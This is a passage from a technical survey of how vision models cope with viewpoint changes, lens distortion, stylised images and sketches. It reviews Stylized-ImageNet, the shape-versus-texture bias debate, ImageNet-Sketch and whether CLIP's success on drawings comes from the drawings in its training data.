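where $f(I_v)$ is the list of numbers that the network produces for the picture from view $v$, and $d$ is the distance between two such lists. They counted the highest-scoring 3% of views as unstable and used a clustering program to divide these into unusual views and accidental ones. An accidental view hides the object's shape, as when a painting appears exactly edge-on.

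| CLIP's accuracy | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos of objects (CO3D), first answer | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| Rendered products (ABO), first five answers | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |

The accidental column is partly unfair to CLIP, because people also see only a thin line when they look at a painting edge-on. The categories are also rough, since a human annotator agreed with the accidental label in only 69% of CLIP's cases, and some of the unstable video frames were blurred or partly blocked. The loss on unusual views, which is about ten points on real videos, is more relevant.

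The nine networks largely agreed on which views were accidental but hardly at all on which were unusual. Two networks with different training might therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, unlike the pair both trained on ImageNet. A simple classifier using only the network's activations could tell unstable views from stable ones with 72% to 77% accuracy on the real videos, which is enough for a rough warning but not for a decision to brake.

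Other tests deliberately look for harmful viewpoints. Michalkiewicz and colleagues describe ViewFool, which searches for the camera positions where a classifier does worst. OmniView found that CLIP and a similar model perform poorly on views that are rare in their training data. For instance, a model may classify a mattress seen from the front as a closed laptop, because laptops appear far more often from that angle. Collections of real photographs such as ObjectNet avoid doubts about rendering, but they vary the background along with the angle.

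### Bending bodies and wide lenses

Animals, people and clothes also change shape, which moving the camera can't reproduce. There is less evidence about how these changes affect vision models. Azulay and Weiss give one striking example, a film of an otter in which a barely visible change of posture makes a network's score for the correct label collapse. Engstrom and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers that moves each pixel by a slightly different amount, keeps the movement smooth across the picture, and searches for the version most likely to cause a mistake. Such an attack shows that harmful deformations exist, but not how often they occur naturally.

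Wide-angle lenses cause a more predictable distortion. An ordinary lens places a point that lies at an angle $\alpha$ from the centre of view at a distance $f\tan\alpha$ from the centre of the picture, where $f$ is the focal length. A common type of fisheye lens places it at $f\alpha$, with $\alpha$ in radians. The two distances are almost equal at 10° (0.176 and 0.175 focal lengths) but not at 60° (1.73 and 1.05). The fisheye picture therefore looks normal in the middle but squeezes objects near the edge towards the centre and bends straight lines.

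Good scores on rotation and shift tests are weak evidence that a model will work well with a car's fisheye parking camera, because the lens distorts the edges of a picture more than the centre, while rotation and shifts treat every part alike. The distortion is the same in every picture from a given lens, and the manufacturer can measure it. An engineer can then apply it to ordinary test pictures and compare accuracy at the centre and the edge, or correct the camera's pictures before the model receives them. However, correction stretches the edges, which makes objects there blurrier.

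### Newer models

Models that answer questions about pictures still change their answers after small shifts or rotations of the picture. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this kind, on multiple-choice questions. Its answer changed for 6% of shifted copies and 12% of rotated ones. For about 17% of pictures, at least one shift changed the answer.

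Under shifts, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. The number of correct answers therefore fell by only 76, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the instability. Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. Some of the changed answers may be legitimate, because the shifts wrapped around the edge of the picture and could alter the correct answer to a question about an object's position.

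*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise when one picture could be a rotated copy of another. The models rarely claimed a match that didn't exist, but they often missed real ones. Commercial models did better than open ones but still failed often. This is a different skill from naming what a rotated picture shows, so the result is only indirect evidence about labelling. A more relevant finding is that the image networks' internal representations of a picture stay similar up to a rotation of about 30° and then become less similar, so a good result within Engstrom's range may not hold for larger rotations.

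Changes of viewpoint remain harder. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares pretrained networks as the camera moves further from the views they were given as examples. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands, a weakness that an average over many kinds of object would hide.

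*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can judge how far a task has progressed when the demonstration comes from a different camera angle. Most models, especially small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse than when the angles matched. Prompting them to reason step by step helped weak models little and strong ones, such as GPT-5 (since superseded), only modestly.

Combining varied training views with information about 3D geometry appears to help robots handle new camera positions. *G³VLA* (2026) reports a test of a simulated robot arm that learned tasks from 16 camera positions and then performed them from eight new ones. The ordinary system succeeded 86.1% of the time from the familiar positions and 80.6% from the new ones. With geometric information added, the figures were 89.1% and 87.0%, so the loss shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.1. Both systems had learned from 16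 viewpoints, however, and a robot trained with a single fixed camera could lose much more if its camera moved.

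## Stylized-ImageNet, the test that removes texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Some surveys call the set ImageNet-Style. Unlike rotating or shifting a photograph, this changes an object's surface but not its position, so a lemur may be covered in brushstrokes instead of fur.

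Stylized-ImageNet tests how well a network recognises objects without their usual texture. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on it, and argued that these networks learn to recognise objects by shape and that this makes them robust to noise and bad weather. The claim that they learn shape has held up better than the claim that learning shape makes them robust.

### Repainting a photograph

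The repainting uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a method that Huang and Belongie introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). It has three steps:

1. The first layers of the classification network VGG-19 process both the photograph and the painting. Each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position.
2. For every filter, the program changes the photograph's map so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's map.
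3. A second network, trained for this purpose, turns the changed maps back into a picture.

The second step is

$$x_{\text{new}}=\mu_{\text{painting}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{painting}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}}\,\big(x-\mu_{\text{photo}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a filter's response at one position in the photograph, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses over all positions in the photograph or the painting.

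Suppose a filter's responses at four positions in the photograph are 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new responses are 6, 6, 14 and 14. The filter still responds more strongly at the last two positions, which preserves the layout of the scene, but its average response and contrast now match the painting's. Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics, the remedy for fog and noise described earlier, uses much the same arithmetic to undo such changes.

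Geirhos and colleagues repainted each photograph once, at full strength, in the style of a painting from a set of 79,434. This removes the texture of fur, skin and wood grain, but also natural colours and much of the fine detail, so a network that fails on these pictures may be missing more than texture.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process pictures only in small patches, here 33 or 9 pixels wide, and can't relate distant parts of a picture to each other.

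| Training → test | ResNet-50 | BagNet-33 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 92.9% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary → stylised | 16.4% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Stylised → stylised | 79.0% | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| Stylised → ordinary | 82.6% | 53.0% | 10.9% |

A model that sees only patches nine pixels wide reaches 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10% on stylised ones, even after training on stylised images. Repainting therefore removes most of the local evidence, as Geirhos and colleagues intended.

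Transfer between the two sets is very uneven. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scores 16.4% on stylised ones, while one trained on stylised photographs scores 82.6% on ordinary ones. The likely reason is that object outlines are useful in both sets, while natural textures are useful only in the ordinary one. The comparison is not quite symmetrical because the stylised training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet. That earlier training probably doesn't explain the result, since BagNet-9 had it too and its accuracy on ordinary photographs still fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after stylised training.

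### A cat with elephant skin

A low score on stylised photographs doesn't prove that a network relies on texture, since it might do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a separate cue-conflict experiment with pictures that could reasonably be labelled two ways, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these pictures with an older, slower method than AdaIN so that their findings would not depend on a single technique.

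The experiment combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, and used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs. It included only source pictures that all four networks in the study recognised. People saw each combined picture for a fifth of a second, then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

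The result is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. People scored 96%, AlexNet 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%. The whole study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials, but these cover nine experiments. Ten people took part in this one, with 12,800 trials between them. Another ten, whom the researchers told to ignore shape and name the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

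The shape-bias percentage leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) repeated the test with a ResNet-50, which chose the shape for 11.7% of pictures and the texture for 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but about 40% of the answers matched neither cue. Small differences between papers mean little because studies also average differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median over categories.

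Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which is much too large a change to be an accident of averaging.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann and colleagues traced the preference for texture mainly to the training images and how developers crop them. Convolution itself seems to matter little, since a version of ResNet-50 that used attention instead had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. They also trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

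Ordinary training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small may contain a dog's fur but not its outline. Training ResNet-50 only on central crops raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Simple alterations to the training images had a larger effect. Each row in the table adds to the one above, and accuracy is top-1. The sketches are drawings of ImageNet categories and have almost no natural texture.

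| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Sketches | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Stronger alterations, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

A network can therefore develop a shape bias without training on any paintings. But accuracy on sketches did not rise in proportion to shape bias. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while the change in the last row raised shape bias by 13.5 points and did not improve accuracy on sketches.

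The ordinary network also contains more information about shape than its answers show. A simple classifier given the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layers could identify the shape in a cue-conflict picture 66% of the time and the texture 81% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Much of the texture bias therefore arises in the last step, where the network converts this output into an answer.

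### Does a preference for shape make a network robust?

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised photographs together, which lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. The training images included none of the benchmark's fifteen corruptions. The researchers attributed the gain to the model's use of shape, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's outline relatively stable.

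Blur does not fit this explanation well. Joint training reduced the error on thirteen corruptions but slightly raised it on zoom blur (from 79.9 to 80.5) and brightness (from 56.6 to 57.8). Training on stylised photographs alone raised the error on blur much more, from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network comes to depend on fine detail and sharp edges because paintings are full of both.

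The network trained only on stylised photographs is a bigger problem for the theory. It had a shape bias of 81%, but its mCE of 77.3 was slightly worse than with ordinary training. Fine-tuning the jointly trained network on ordinary photographs raised its clean accuracy from 74.6% to 76.7%, but also raised its mCE from 69.3 to 73.8, losing more than half of the mCE improvement over ordinary training.

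A defender of the theory could argue that stylised training hid the network's robustness by making it worse at everything. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) gives this argument some support. It reports 39.8% accuracy on corrupted images for a network trained only on stylised images and 41.1% for an ordinary one. Their accuracies on clean images were 60.2% and 76.2%, so the stylised-only network kept 66% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary one kept 54%.

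In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) removed this difficulty by comparing networks that all had a clean accuracy of about 87%. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories and added different kinds of altered images to the training data. One kind was edge maps, white-on-black line drawings that a separate network made from the photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network labelled by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

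| Images used in training besides ordinary photographs | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps classified images by shape four times as often as the ordinary one but did worse on corrupted images. The most robust network classified by shape only 22 times. Every network trained on painted styles became more robust, and the gain was largest when the painted images still looked partly like photographs. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising is strong data augmentation and that the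 shape bias is mostly a by-product.

Their results show that a preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust, but they don't rule out that shape sometimes helps. Line drawings are very unlike photographs, and a network might learn outlines from them that it can't find in a blurred or noisy picture. The main experiments are also small, although Mummadi and colleagues extended them to 200 categories and larger networks.

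Gavrikov and Keuper compared far more methods, using 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. The table below shows some of their results. The last column is an average over 19 corruptions, the 15 in ImageNet-C plus its four extra ones.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
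| PRIME | 32% | 76.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| Stylised photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |

The modern training recipe produces a lower shape bias than ordinary training and is nine points more accurate on corrupted images. The two networks with the strongest shape bias do worse than the ordinarily trained one. Across all 48 networks, a stronger shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and did not predict robustness to corruption.

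A preference for shape correlated moderately with better results on sketches, artworks and stylised photographs, at least among networks without adversarial training. However, one of the three datasets in this comparison was Stylized-ImageNet, which favours networks trained on it. A preference for shape should still help when the usual texture is missing, and Hermann and colleagues' networks also improved on sketches. A developer whose product must recognise drawings has some reason to encourage this preference, but varied augmentation is the better choice for a noisy camera.

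Stylised training still helps. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, joint training gained 5.8 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions and 3.6 on Mintun and colleagues' set of dissimilar corruptions. The second gain is about 63% of the first, a proportion similar to AugMix's, so the improvement does not come only from brushstrokes resembling the test's corruptions.

### Was there a texture bias at all?

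Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They see three faults in the cue-conflict pictures and the way people answered:

- The texture pictures carry colour and pieces of shape as well as texture.
- The texture fills the background too, so it covers far more of the picture than the object does.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

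*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that correcting the second fault, by erasing the texture from the background, raises an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as stylised training does. A network may label a picture "elephant" because elephant skin covers all of it, even if the network can recognise an elephant in a normal photograph without the skin.

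Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time to measure how much recognition depends on each cue, rather than which cue is preferred. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed colour, or cut the photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that remained. Twenty people took part and chose from written category names instead of icons.

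| | No overall outline | No local shape | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing and lost most of it only when the researchers broke up local shapes. If the model depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it most.

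The best counterargument is that one operation removes much more than the other. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a filter almost identical to theirs leaves about 52% of a picture's texture, while the six-by-six shuffle leaves about 18% of its shape. Removing half of one cue and four fifths of the other can't show which matters more. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which may themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete removal and the artefacts.

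The disagreement is partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same evidence local shape. In both accounts, ResNet-50 relies heavily on small local patterns, and both groups find that training can change this.

The features a model relies on also depend on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial photographs, smoothing the texture badly hurt its performance, probably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in surface pattern. Many of their medical models relied on colour. Training either kind of model to ignore texture and colour could discard information it needs.

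Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict pictures are hard to read. When 88 people tried to name the cues, their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who can't make out a texture will naturally answer with the shape, which may account for part of the 96%.

Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shapes and textures in separate pictures, with ten categories that people know by shape (such as an hourglass) and ten that they know by texture (such as a strawberry). For each cue, the score is

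$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels for picture $i$. A correct first choice earns 1, a second choice ½ and a hundredth choice 0.01. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, against 0.77 on the old one.

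That balance depends on the categories, since easier textures or harder shapes would shift it. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is a weak check. Because the two cues never conflict within one picture, the test measures what a network can recognise but not which cue it would follow if they did.

Even so, it weakens one argument against shape. Adversarial training strongly raises the shape preference on the old test but has no clear effect on the new one, so the adversarially trained network in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison may not rely on shape as much as its 72% suggests. Mummadi and colleagues' argument is safer because they measured reliance on shape in a second way. When they shuffled the pieces of pictures, the network trained on edge maps got 28% right, the one trained on stylised photographs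 36%, and the ordinary one 42%, as we would expect if the edge-map network relied most on shape.

### Vision-language models

Image networks trained with captions are much closer to people in how they use shape. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP came closest to people overall and kept almost the same share of its accuracy as they did when local shape was removed. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, although the old test showed that preference in only one of them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a marked shift towards shape on a small collection of tiny images when language guides a network's training.

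Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions may encourage a preference for shape by rewarding a network for capturing what a picture means. But captions are not necessary, since DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, also preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' test. More data is not sufficient to produce this preference. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional pictures still had the ordinary shape bias of 21%.

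These results concern image networks, so they don't establish how a current chat model, which combines such a network with a large language model, would label a cat with elephant skin. Human-like use of shape doesn't guarantee robustness either, since unadapted CLIP mislabelled most pictures at the highest severity of ImageNet-C.

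## ImageNet-Sketch, the test on drawings

Stylized-ImageNet covers an object's natural texture with brushstrokes, whereas a pencil drawing of a dog has no colour and very little texture, yet people recognise it easily. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 such drawings, to test whether networks trained on photographs can recognise them too.

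Networks trained only on ImageNet mostly can't recognise the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP and its successors do far better, and researchers disagree about why. These models may have learned to generalise from photographs to drawings, or they may have trained on so many drawings that the test is no longer unfamiliar. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

### How the set was made

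For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for black-and-white pictures using "sketch of" followed by the category's name. They took 100 results per category and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different category. They aimed for 50 drawings per category and, where fewer remained, added flipped and rotated copies.

ImageNet-Sketch uses drawings because a network can score well on photographs without learning what an object looks like as a whole. Photographers usually find sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a patch of blue water is a good clue to which animal a picture shows. Black-and-white drawings lack most such local clues, leaving mainly the lines and how they fit together.

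Earlier collections of sketches had 7, 125 or 345 categories, and none matched ImageNet's list. ImageNet-Sketch's pictures are not altered copies of ImageNet's test photographs, unlike those in ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. This makes the test more independent but its results harder to interpret. When a network fails on a drawing of a guitar, the cause may be the drawing style, an unusual pose or the artist's choice of guitar.

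ImageNet-Sketch contains some photographs by mistake. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues checked 1,000 of its pictures by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) and found 49 photographs and 14 ambiguous cases. At that rate, the full set would contain about 2,500 photographs. They would hardly affect a model that scores 70%, but they could account for a noticeable part of a 12% score. The ImageNet-Sketch paper gives the set's size as 50,000 pictures, while the dataset catalogue for the machine-learning library TensorFlow lists 50,889.

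### Patch-wise adversarial regularisation

Wang and colleagues built the test partly to evaluate their own training method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), which discourages a network from relying on small patches. "Adversarial" here means that two parts of the system train against each other. Nobody attacks the images. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on photographs in the usual way.
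2. Attach a small extra classifier to an early layer. At each position, this layer describes one patch of the picture as a list of numbers, and the extra classifier tries to name the object from that list alone.
3. Train the extra classifier to do this as well as it can.
4. At the same time, adjust the early layer to make the extra classifier fail, while the network as a whole must still label the picture correctly.

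The network therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)_{i,j}),y\big),$$

where $g$ is the early part of the network, $f$ the rest, $h$ the extra classifier, $m\times n$ the number of positions, and $\lambda$ the weight of the second term. Because of the minus sign, the network is rewarded when the patch classifier makes mistakes. If one patch of fur is enough to identify an Afghan hound, the early layer has to stop describing it so clearly, and the later layers have to combine evidence from several places.

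Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and trained it with PAR for five more passes through ImageNet's photographs. The table compares the result with those of other methods intended to make networks rely less on superficial features.

| Training of AlexNet | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0% |
| InfoDrop | 12.2% |
| HEX | 12.9% |
| PAR | 13.1% |
| DANN, which also trains on unlabelled drawings | 13.6% |
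| Jigen, with extra data augmentation | 14.7% |
| PAR, with extra data augmentation | 14.9% |

PAR gained one percentage point, and the extra augmentation added nearly two more. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, that augmentation included turning patches of the photographs grey, a simple way to prepare a network for pictures without colour.

PAR correctly labelled 1,617 drawings that the ordinary network got wrong, but mislabelled 1,098 that the ordinary network got right, so the net gain was small. Some of the improvements were the kind that Wang and colleagues hoped for. For example, the ordinary network labelled an Afghan hound a mop, with 74% confidence, and PAR corrected it. But PAR mistook three keyboards for crossword puzzles.

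PAR helped much more on PACS, a small collection with seven categories. AlexNet, trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, labelled 54.0% of the sketches correctly without PAR and 62.6% with it. Seven categories are much easier to tell apart by overall shape than the thousand in ImageNet-Sketch, many of which are dog breeds. Wang and colleagues warn that PAR can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where local patterns are often good clues.

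Later methods raised the scores further. The dataset's page, *ImageNet Sketch* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), lists 18.1% for an AlexNet trained with random filters. The highest score listed is 30.9%, for the ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained on altered photographs.

### CLIP's lead on drawings

The largest version of CLIP that OpenAI presented in 2021 labelled 60.2% of the drawings correctly, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. A smaller version, which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared with other networks, was less accurate than an ImageNet-trained network on photographs but much more accurate on drawings:

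| Network | ImageNet photographs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 77.2% | 27.6% |
| Small CLIP, trained by OpenAI | 63.4% | 42.3% |
| Small CLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% |

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The two CLIP models have the same design and almost the same accuracy on photographs, but they differ by seven points on drawings. The most obvious difference between them is their training data.

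Learning from captions doesn't seem to be the cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Captions may still help a little during testing, because the user can mention drawings in the label phrases, which an ordinary classifier doesn't use. For testing on ImageNet, *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists phrases that include "a sketch of a" and "a doodle of a", followed by the category.

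Scores have risen since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 71.9% for PEcore (the model from *Perception Encoder*), 71.8% for SigLIP 2 and 71.3% for DINOv3, compared with 65.4% for DINOv2. DINOv3 learned from pictures without captions, which is further evidence that captions aren't necessary. These figures aren't directly comparable with CLIP's 60.2%, because they come from classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. CoCa, a 2022 model that learned from captioned pictures, scored higher, at 77.6%, without such a classifier.

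### Removing the most similar training pictures

A web collection of 400 million pictures will contain some of the drawings that Google returns for "sketch of a magpie". In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 1,553 test drawings, or 3.1% of the test set, in LAION-400M. They found near-copies of only 18 in ImageNet's training photographs. Even if CLIP had memorised all 1,553, this would explain only about three percentage points of its score.

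Pictures that are merely similar could matter more. A CLIP network produces a list of numbers for each picture, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical pictures. Drawings whose closest match in LAION-400M had a similarity of 0.38 were labelled correctly 35% of the time, compared with 69% for drawings with a match close to 1. This correlation alone doesn't show that similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, since popular subjects may be easier to draw and to recognise.

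They therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again from the beginning. They started with LAION-200M, a version of the collection without its many internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test drawing $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was closer:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

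The procedure deleted 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the web collection. None of the remaining pictures was more similar to a test drawing than the closest picture in ImageNet was.

Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs hardly changed (68.7% before, 68.3% after). The trend among ImageNet-trained networks suggests that a network with that accuracy on photographs would get only about 14% of the drawings right. The most similar pictures therefore accounted for roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned features that generalise better because of the scale and diversity of its training data.

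The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that CLIP doesn't depend on having trained on near-copies of the test drawings. But the rule deletes only pictures very close to a particular test drawing, so millions of other drawings stayed in the collection. The researchers counted 8.9 million remaining LAION pictures that came close to the cut-off for deletion, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. They point out that CLIP might still have learned to recognize a sketch of a dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

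### Separating photographs from renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style instead of only the closest matches. They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They then trained classifiers on these examples, ran them on all 200 million pictures, and kept only the pictures classified with high confidence.

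This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Renditions therefore make up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 study's strictest pruning covered six test sets at once. The classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after that pruning, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

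Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the small version of CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million pictures each. They also cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers, which cut ImageNet-Sketch to 34,564 pictures. The last column shows the average across seven test sets of drawings, paintings and other renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
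|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. The random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which could improve accuracy in ways that are hard to trace.

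The result is strong evidence that CLIP needs drawings in its training data to recognise drawings well. The model still learned something about drawings from photographs alone, since its score of 17.8% is far above the less than 1% expected from guessing. In another experiment, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

These results may not hold for larger models. The networks in this study labelled only about 40% of natural images correctly, and current models train on far more pictures. On most of the rendition sets, the natural-only model scored about 40% as high as a model trained on a random sample of equal size. That ratio stayed stable as the collections grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so a sudden improvement at larger scale seems unlikely, though this is an extrapolation. The researchers also did not balance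 the objects in the two collections, so some of the difference may come from the objects shown in the renditions rather than their style.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CLIP needs to have trained on drawings, but not on a close match for each test drawing. It probably applies what it learned about a familiar style to objects that rarely appeared in that style during training. ImageNet-Sketch was designed to test the harder task of recognising objects in a style missing from the training data, but it no longer tests this for web-scale models.

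Adding drawings to the training data works for a developer who only wants a model that recognizes drawings. How many to add is less clear, because the study recommends one to three natural images per rendition in its text but reverses the ratio in a figure caption. An equal mix falls within both ranges.

### Who needs a model that reads drawings

The most direct use is image search. Someone who remembers the shape of a chair but not its name can draw it to find matching photographs. *SeCo-SBIR* (2026) describes such a system built on CLIP. Its users' drawings may be harder to recognize than those in ImageNet-Sketch, which came from a web search and probably include many finished illustrations. The paper on the *sketchy database*, a collection made for this kind of search, notes that people exaggerate an elephant's ears, put a smile on a spider or draw limbs as sticks. A company building such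 a search tool should test it on drawings by its own users.

A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could be misleading for a vision model used in a car. A model scores well by giving a drawing of an object the same label as the object itself, but a braking system has to distinguish a child painted on the back of a bus from a real one.

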